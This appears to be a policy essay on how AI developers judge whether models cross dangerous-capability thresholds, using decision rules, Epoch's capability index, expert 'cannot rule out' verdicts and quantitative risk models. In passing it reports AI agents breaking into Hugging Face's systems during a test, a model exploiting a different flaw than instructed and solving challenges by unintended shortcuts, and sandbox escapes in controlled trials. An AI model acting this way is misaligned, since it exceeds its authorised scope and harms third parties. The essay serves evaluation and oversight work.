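The rule is only as good as its estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a statistician can't supply that estimate. The OIML guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. For AI, the developer has an obvious conflict of interest, because it would lose sales from most false alarms while the public would suffer much of the harm from a miss. But outsiders can use the formula to infer the estimate behind a developer's decision. A developer that calculates a crossing probability of 25% and carries on anyway is behaving as if a miss were less than three times as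 bad as a false alarm, which is hard to defend if the threshold concerns biological weapons.

The rule also treats every miss as equally bad, whether the model is just past the threshold or far beyond it. And it leaves out the option of more testing, which is often sensible when the probability is near the limit. In the example, though, running more of the same tasks wouldn't help much. The developer would do better to spend the money on stronger elicitation or on finding out where the threshold lies.

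### A working system: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI already calculates posterior distributions for the ability of leading models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the underlying method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper's error bars showed how far a model's estimated ability could shift before the fit to the data became 5% worse. These error bars are a reasonable test of sensitivity, but they don't give a probability.

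Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the ECI on November 4, 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how the index works. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0% to 100%:

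expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

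Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It gives capability and difficulty wide, flat priors and makes no assumptions about release dates or computing power. A sampling program then normally does four runs of 1,000 draws each. Each draw is a set of plausible values for every model and benchmark, and values that fit the scores well turn up more often. A model's published ECI is the average of its draws, and the 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile.

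Anyone who has the draws can calculate the probability that a model is above a given level, which is the share of its draws above that level. If a regulator set the threshold at an ECI of 175 and 1,200 of a model's 4,000 draws were higher, the probability would be 30%. Similarly, the probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it has the higher ECI. This comparison accounts for correlated errors, because both models' values in a draw depend on the same benchmark difficulties.

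The method is less reliable for very small probabilities. A probability of 0.2% would rest on only eight of 4,000 draws. Successive draws also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than independent draws would. Epoch AI's minimum standard is that the 4,000 draws be equivalent to 400 independent ones. At that minimum, eight draws could provide less evidence than a single independent draw.

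The intervals also depend on choices in the statistical model. The curve that Epoch AI uses for random variation can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticised the index in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* because the results depend on that adjustment. The adjustment matters most for the strongest models, which have the most scores of 100% and are the most likely to be near a danger threshold.

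Saturation, where scores are so high that a test no longer registers gains, widens the uncertainty for the same models. *a benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely one benchmark result determines a model's ECI. In its simplified model, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

### Why that is still not the probability of a dangerous capability

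A 30% chance that a model's ECI is above 175 does not mean a 30% chance that the model can help someone build a weapon, partly because no score on the scale is defined as dangerous. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw. The draws therefore show no uncertainty about those two models, and would give a probability of exactly zero that GPT-5 is above 151. That zero results from how Epoch AI defined the scale and doesn't measure how well anyone understands GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's value can also shift when new data on other models arrive, so a level of 175 might not mean quite the same thing a year later.

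The index also measures general ability rather than the specific abilities that are dangerous. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected from their overall ability on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A model with a moderate ECI could similarly be unusually good at virology.

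High general scores don't guarantee practical competence either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record with an ECI of 174. A few days later, Epoch AI tested it and five other models on its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indices for single fields, such as mathematics and software engineering, and a Cyber ECI that adds cybersecurity benchmarks missing from the general version. A high Cyber ECI is better evidence of hacking ability than a high general ECI, but someone still has to decide which score corresponds to a dangerous attacker.

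Finally, the posterior describes the scores that models actually got and has no term for what better elicitation would have added. In the notation of the worked example, Epoch AI has carefully estimated something like p, but a safety decision also needs g and t. A developer could add them, and Anthropic may be well placed to try. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a version of the index that Anthropic reports with its models, which uses the company's internal benchmarks. Anthropic published those results only as a plot, so outsiders have no draws to count.

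### The charge of false precision

Critics usually complain that a crossing probability looks like a measurement when much of it is guesswork. Lingenfelter, who likes Bayesian methods, warns that exact arithmetic can make rough inputs look firm. Recht (2026) goes further in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* and argues that most uncertainty can't be quantified. According to Recht, forecasters who say they have quantified uncertainty have nearly always drawn error bars, usually by assuming a bell curve and extending the bars two standard deviations either way.

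That is uncomfortably close to the method in the 20-of-50 example, where the 25% depends on two assumptions, the 8 points and the 10 points. But the developer can vary each input within a believable range and report how the probability changes, alongside the 25%.

| Input changed, with the others held fixed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| Average elicitation gap of 5 or 20 points instead of 10 | 16% | 51% |
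| Cut-off centred on 65 or 55 instead of 60 | 16% | 37% |
| Either of the informative priors | 19% | 46% |
| Correlation of +0.5 or −0.5 between gap and cut-off | 20% | 29% |

The probability is somewhere between 15% and 50%. That range is wide, but every figure in the table is well above 5%, so a developer that regards a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm should act whichever assumptions it prefers. With the cut-off uncertain by 10 points, even an elicitation gap of exactly zero leaves the probability just over the 5% limit. If a miss were only three times as bad, the limit would be 25%, and the decision would depend on which assumptions the developer believed. The table also shows that more research would be most useful on the elicitation gap.

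Varying the inputs doesn't test the structure of the calculation. For example, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable Bayesian models to METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. All four describe the past about equally well, but they disagree strongly about the future. An analyst who had tried only one would have reported an interval that was much too narrow. Reporting several models addresses this problem, but it still leaves out any model the analyst didn't think of.

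Evaluators in other fields can check their probabilities against results. If a method is sound, about a quarter of the cases it gives a 25% probability should turn out to be crossings. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) runs this check on simulated factories, where the right answer is known, and warns that the bell-curve formula may be inaccurate when samples are small. A complete check is impossible for an AI system because its true capability is never observed. But the example is most sensitive to the elicitation gap, and a developer could test its estimate of that gap by recording it when it releases a model and comparing it a year later with what users managed to get out of the model.

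Recht's objection still applies to failures that nobody has listed. Like a spoiled test, they matter most when the calculated probability is very small. So the 0.2% figure in the 20-of-50 example, which leaves out everything that is hard to quantify, deserves the most suspicion.

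## The third view: weigh all the evidence and act when a crossing cannot be ruled out

At most leading developers, experts weigh test scores alongside everything else they know about a model, and the company adds safeguards if the experts can't rule out that the model has crossed the capability threshold.

Google DeepMind relies on deliberation among experts rather than a single score. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it calls this a "holistic, expert-led decision". The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro included written tests, outside evaluators' findings, early results from a laboratory trial with novices, and red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. If the experts can't rule out a crossing, the company formally labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level) and applies safeguards to match. In its current framework, Google also considers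 what it learns from monitoring released models, and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

### What scores leave out

The first reason to rely on judgment is that a score can easily mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with a cut-off score of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, which would put it below the cut-off. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Without refusals, Astra would have scored somewhere between 63% and 90%, which could be above or below the cut-off.

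Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task it couldn't exploit the flaw described in the instructions, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of these old flaws in training, which would inflate the score.

Reading transcripts can also justify counting a doubtful result. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 hard cybersecurity challenges through shortcuts the designers hadn't intended. Google DeepMind's experts examined what the model had done, judged that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them as solved.

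Even an accurate score measures only part of what an attacker needs. Google DeepMind describes the information in its multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. For automated AI research, the company doesn't try to model the harm numerically, because the scenarios are abstract and there is no historical data. Its experts chose thresholds that they judged, all things considered, to call for stronger precautions. Calculating the probability of crossing one would require putting a number on that judgment.

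The other half of the view is about when to act. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. A developer that waits for a firm answer will wait longest over the models it has most reason to worry about. If it applies the safeguards first, it can keep testing without leaving the public exposed.

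### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 protections, one step above the existing baseline, if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using CBRN weapons.

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below that threshold. But the model had improved on some weapons-related tasks, and the trend suggested that later models would soon be near or past the threshold. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to need practice running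 them.

Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some CBRN tasks, including acquiring a virus. Some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but it did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the ASL-2 baseline because that model's gains were more modest.

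The new protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around them, and tightened security to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model. It said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed that the baseline protections were enough.

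Anthropic explained the decision in words and gave no probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It also withheld the attack scenarios it had prioritized, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. Readers therefore know that Opus 4 was better than its predecessor, but not how much better it would have had to be to cross the threshold.

### Astra: a suspected crossing and then a finding

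OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026, with higher stakes. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences.) The other is to work out a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the whole attack, when told only what it should achieve.

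On August 7, OpenAI announced that, given strong preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and discussions with experts. It did not give any scores or a probability.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Separately, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking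 a cybersecurity test.

Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Because of the doubts about ExploitBench, the company had built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. In that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but no hints. OpenAI reports that the model took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run commands on the host computer. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a second trial, the model started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a hardened operating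 system within 12 hours.

The system card also gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, one tier below Critical. Irregular ran the last three tests in this table.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking out of software like OpenAI's own internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The "Elite" challenges in the same set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
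| Long, multi-stage attacks solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own trials succeeded against one browser and one operating system. Whether that amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of judgment, and a stricter reader could have concluded that Astra fell short. The system card reports Irregular's finding but doesn't explain how OpenAI weighed it against its own results. Still, the company resolved the doubt against its commercial interest, which counts in favour of its experts.

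OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, their configurations and the details of the attacks, because some systems might still be unpatched. It released the model on September 3 with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

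### What "cannot rule out" means

Strictly speaking, nobody can rule out anything that has a probability above zero. Experts who say they have ruled out a crossing must mean that its probability is below some limit, even if they have never written the limit down. In that sense, the third view is the same as the second view with the numbers left unstated.

Under the cost rule from the second view, experts who call a crossing "ruled out" at any probability up to r are treating a miss as (1 − r)/r times as bad as a false alarm, even if they never state r.

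| Highest probability that experts still call "ruled out" | Implied cost of a miss compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad |
| 5% | 19 times as bad |
| 20% | 4 times as bad |
| 50% | equally bad |

If a company's experts rule out a crossing only when its probability is below 1%, the company will say it "cannot rule out" a crossing for a model with a 2% chance of having crossed and for one with a 60% chance. But at 2%, it should probably run a better test and take temporary precautions in the meantime, while at 60% it should expect to need the safeguards permanently and plan the release around them.

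The published wording gives only hints of how likely each company thought a crossing was. OpenAI's reference to strong performance suggests that it thought one fairly likely. Anthropic's mention of a return to ASL-2 suggests that it saw a real chance that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists "more evaluation needed" for CBRN risk, which could fit almost any probability. The company added safeguards while it investigated.

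The phrase does make the developer responsible for producing the evidence. The imprecisely measured model from the start has a 16% crossing probability. If the developer had to act only once the evidence showed that a crossing was more likely than not, this model would pass, and a vague test would benefit the developer because its results are seldom conclusive. If the developer has to rule out a crossing, with a limit of 5% on its probability, the model fails. The developer then has a reason to pay for a better test, because an uncertain result delays the release.

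But this works only if "ruled out" has a stable meaning, and the people who decide what it means usually work for the company that wants to release the model. They will find it easier to admit doubt when the precaution disrupts little. Anthropic could release Opus 4 with its classifiers running and keep investigating. For Astra, doubt meant pausing work and delaying a flagship product. If a threshold required a long halt, the pressure to conclude that a crossing had been ruled out would be much greater. A limit written down beforehand would help here for the same reason that a fixed cut-off does.

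### What Astra's confirmation can show

Astra seems to support the rule, though it doesn't prove that the rule works. OpenAI acted on a suspicion and judged less than a month later that the suspicion was right. If it had waited for a finding, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

The Astra case is some evidence of what OpenAI means by "cannot rule out." Suppose the phrase typically meant either a 2% or a 60% chance of a crossing. A confirmed crossing is 30 times as likely at 60%, so Astra is decent evidence that OpenAI doesn't reserve the phrase for remote possibilities. It is much weaker evidence for 60% over 30%, since a crossing is only twice as likely at 60%.

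Google DeepMind, by contrast, later cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If the two companies apply the same standard, which is doubtful, and every rate of true crossings was equally plausible beforehand, one confirmed case and one false alarm give a 90% range of about 14% to 86% for that rate. Two cases are too few to show whether these alarms are usually right.

A high rate of false alarms also would not show that the rule was bad. A developer that follows the cost rule with a limit of 5% will act on models that have a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, and 19 out of 20 of those models will not have crossed it. Adding safeguards to Deep Think may have been a good decision even though the model turned out not to need them.

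The more serious gap is that any misses would be among the models that experts cleared, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than those they flagged. Developers have less reason to keep investigating a model after clearing it. If a company clears 20 models and each independently has a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, the chance that at least one has crossed is about 64%, but a record made up of cases like Astra would never show it. To test the rule properly, someone would have to re-examine cleared models with better tools and try to prove the experts wrong.

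The confirmation was also a judgment by OpenAI. The browser and operating-system attacks are facts, but the same company that had raised the suspicion concluded that they amount to the Critical level.

### Can outsiders check the experts?

A company that relies on judgment asks the public to trust that its experts are competent and free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found little in companies' policies to support that trust. They scored 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest, at 34%.

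Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. These scores measure what the companies had written down by late 2025, and a company may be more careful in practice. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies.

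In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly against relying on opaque judgment. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, is writing mainly about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra doesn't discuss Astra's rating, but much of the argument applies to any expert verdict given without its evidence.

Cotra thinks companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or refute, so it is too early to talk about auditing them. Companies and outside investigators first need to publish far more evidence. Competitors could then learn one another's methods in enough detail to try them, which legal and social barriers rarely let them do in private. Outside scientists could also join the argument, and their incentives are different because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company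 employees from moving fast. Publication would also expose poor evaluators, since nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one when the investigator reports only a verdict.

The last point applies more strongly to a company's own experts. On August 7, OpenAI's readers had nothing to check its verdict against. The system card four weeks later was much better by Cotra's standard, because it contained enough detail for a reader to notice the tension between Irregular's finding and OpenAI's conclusion, and to disagree with the company.

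Developers have two replies. The first, which is true, is that published numbers can mislead. "100% on ExploitBench" overstates what Astra could do with unfamiliar flaws, while "63%" on the biology test probably understates what it knew. But OpenAI dealt with this by publishing both numbers along with the reasons to distrust them. If a score is misleading, that is a reason to explain it, and outsiders need the explanation to judge the experts.

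The companies' second reply, that some evidence would help attackers, is stronger. Instructions for breaking into an unpatched browser would be dangerous to publish, and a ranked list of the most promising routes to a biological weapon might be too. Cotra accepts that redactions are sometimes necessary and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code. OpenAI has shown its detailed biological scenarios to selected outside experts, which allows some scrutiny without publication, but the public must trust the reviewers.

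Neither reply justifies withholding the probability. An attacker would learn almost nothing more from "about 40%" than from "cannot rule out." A number wouldn't satisfy Cotra without the evidence behind it, but it would make the experts accountable in a way the phrase doesn't. Each expert could write down a probability when the company first warns of a possible crossing, and the company could publish these figures once it reaches a finding. If OpenAI had done this on August 7, readers could now tell which experts had thought a crossing likely and which had thought it a remote possibility.

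## The fourth view: estimate the probability of harm instead

A capability threshold sorts models into two groups, but the danger they pose probably rises gradually with capability. Suppose a model at the threshold of 60 has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that chance doubles with every 10 points of capability. The chance is then about 0.93% for a model at 59 and 1.07% for a model at 61. A developer with a single threshold would put strong safeguards on the model at 61 but not the one at 59, though they are almost equally dangerous. It would also treat the model at 61 like a model at 90, which has an 8% chance.

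On the fourth view, the developer should estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Capability is one input, along with how many people want to cause the harm, how well their targets defend themselves and whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI released Astra after finding that it met the Critical threshold. By then, the open question was whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, which a crossing probability doesn't measure.

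Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation that also rates developers' safety policies. They object that those policies measure capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. A capability that seems harmless alone may also become dangerous in combination with another, and a separate threshold for each would miss this.

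### Why the best estimate is not enough

An estimate of harm still depends on the uncertainty about capability. The model that solved 20 of 50 tasks had a best estimate of 50.4 and about a 25% probability of having crossed the threshold. Suppose the yearly probability of harm is 1% if the model has crossed the threshold and zero otherwise. The overall yearly probability of harm is then 25% × 1%, or about 0.25%. An analyst who used only the best estimate would get zero, because 50.4 is below the threshold of 60.

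The correct method is to calculate the harm at each plausible capability level and average the results, weighting each by its probability. This method also applies if risk rises gradually. The table applies both methods to the same model, using a standard deviation of 14.5 points for the model's distance from the threshold.

| How the yearly probability of harm depends on capability | Using the best estimate only | Averaging over all plausible values |
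|---|---|---|
| 1% above the threshold, zero below | 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% at the threshold, doubling every 10 points | 0.5% | 0.85% |

In the gradual case, the average is higher because surprises in the two directions don't cancel. If the model is 10 points better than expected, the risk doubles, which adds 0.5 percentage points. If it is 10 points worse, the risk halves, which removes only about 0.25.

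The two rows also differ by a factor of more than three, although the risk at the threshold is 1% in both. So a developer that knows the crossing probability still needs to know how harm depends on capability, which a risk model is meant to establish.

### Building a risk model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models for cyberattacks. Each starts with a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a method. In one, criminal gangs of about ten people attack companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gangs get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom.

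The expected yearly harm is a product of four terms:

number of gangs × attempts per gang per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The analysts first estimate these without AI. Some estimates are long chains of guesses. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks. They assumed that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 80 go after companies of this size, that 32 both steal and encrypt data, and that 10 get in through software flaws. For attempts per gang, they got 150, 350 and 400 a year from three lines of reasoning and settled on 200.

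They then split the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack fails if any stage fails. Each stage's probability is its chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded, so the analysts can multiply these probabilities to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each number. No benchmark measures the chance of breaking into a mid-sized company, so experts have to estimate it from benchmark tasks. They suppose that a particular task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a gang with full access to that system is to complete a given stage. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which gives a rough curve from benchmark score to probability. The ransomware model uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench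 has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine did this for the ransomware scenario. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their differences in a session run by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and estimated again.

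One scenario can take such experts up to a month of part-time work. To cover all nine, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

### One model's inputs and outputs

The table gives the most likely value of each input in the ransomware scenario. The AI columns come from the simulated experts. "Late-2025 AI" means a system that solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Four stages already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, so Murray and colleagues did not ask for new estimates, and the table holds them fixed. The last row is the product of the inputs.

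| Input | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Completing the other four stages | 59% | 59% | 59% |
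| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Yearly damage | $102m | about $250m | about $560m |

No single input changes dramatically between the first two columns. But small gains multiply, and the yearly damage more than doubles.

Multiplying the most likely values ignores the ranges that the experts gave, so Murray and colleagues had a computer draw values from those ranges 100,000 times and calculate the damage each time. With late-2025 AI, the most likely result was $103 million a year, and 90% of the results lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely result was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

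The $103 million isn't directly comparable to the $102 million in the table, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The $102 million is a simple product, while the $103 million is the most likely loss in a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. If the simulated losses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $450 million with late-2025 AI and $780 million with the stronger AI. An insurer that charged for the most likely loss would collect less than a quarter of its expected payouts.

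When Murray and colleagues compared averages, late-2025 AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent reduction in the other two was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

The human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of success at each stage but disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs. The estimate of total harm therefore depends heavily on which experts are asked.

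Some of the links between benchmark and harm are also weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, to estimate how often victims would pay, and they acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks suits ransom negotiations. They also treat the number of gangs as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

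As with a published crossing probability, though, readers can substitute their own inputs. Someone who thinks AI mostly brings in new criminals can change the 12 gangs to 50, which raises the simple product to about $1 billion.

### Where acceptable levels come from

A harm estimate leads to a decision only if someone has said how much harm is too much. Other industries have done this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. Murray and colleagues note that US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

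Supporters of AI risk models like to cite the history of the nuclear benchmark. In 1975 the Commission published the first study to calculate the probability of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had also found that small failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island later that year began with small failures. The study was useful for showing where the danger lay, even though its probabilities were doubtful.

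The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. Attackers, unlike pumps and valves, adapt when defences improve. An AI risk model has to rely on expert opinion at many points where a nuclear model can use data.

For AI, Murray and colleagues suggest setting a limit for a whole category of harm, estimating what share of that harm each modelled scenario represents, and then calculating how much the safeguards must achieve. A developer can't work this out from a capability threshold, which can only show that safeguards are needed. Suppose a regulator would accept $1 billion a year in extra damage from AI-assisted ransomware, and the scenario above represents a tenth of that category of harm. Its share of the limit is $100 million a year. By the simple product, late-2025 AI adds about $150 million, so safeguards would have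 to prevent a third of the increase. The stronger AI adds about $460 million, so safeguards would have to prevent nearly four-fifths of it.

Nobody has yet set such a limit with legal force. METR's example of a developer that keeps its lifetime risk of causing a catastrophe below 1% was only an illustration. Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that do are expected to model and estimate serious risks and judge whether those risks are acceptable, but the code has no counterpart to the nuclear benchmark. Each company writes its own acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of capability with a safety margin, and may add estimates of risk. The code therefore combines the first view with an optional version of the fourth.

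That leaves the company deciding how much risk the public should bear, the same conflict of interest as under the cost-ratio rule. A regulator setting a numerical limit would at least have less to gain from a release.

### Many systems at once

Limits for a single system can also mislead, because small risks add up. A fleet of 400 reactors that only just met the nuclear benchmark would have a 63% chance of at least one core-damaging accident in 25 years.

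Each of the 20 cleared models in the third view had an independent 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, so by the same arithmetic there was a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one had. Twenty developers could each apply a sensible 5% limit and together make a crossing likely. To keep the combined chance to 5%, each system's chance of crossing would have to be below about 0.26%.

Independence matters a lot. Evaluators at different companies use similar tests and probably share some blind spots. In the extreme case, where either all 20 systems have crossed or none has, the chance of at least one crossing is only 5%, but if it happens, all 20 systems are dangerous. The expected number of crossings is still one, the same as if the systems were independent.

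The effect on harm depends on how the systems get used. Suppose again that a system above the threshold brings a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If each dangerous system attracts its own attackers, the total chance from all 20 is about 1% a year, whether or not their errors are related. If the same few attackers would use whichever dangerous system they could find, a second one adds little. The total is 64% of 1%, or 0.64%, if the errors are independent, and 0.05% if the systems can only cross the threshold together.

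A regulator can add this up, but a single developer usually can't, because it doesn't know its competitors' crossing probabilities. This is another reason to publish these probabilities.

### Are the experts' probabilities any good?

The main objection to the fourth view is that its numbers come from people who may not know how likely the harm is. Biological weapons are the hardest case because there are so few attacks to learn from. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The questions concerned the year 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's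 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. If the estimate is right, that would justify expensive safeguards. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, cites as partial support a review in which six experts and five superforecasters arrived at similar medians. But all of them gave wide ranges, and people who rely on the same thin evidence can easily agree on a wrong answer.

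One link in the chain has been tested. Forecasters predicted the result of a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with practical biology, the same trial in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also thought that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. A risk model needs this step from a trial result to a probability of harm, but it has not yet been tested.

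Forecasts of AI capabilities have a longer record, but recent ones have been poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

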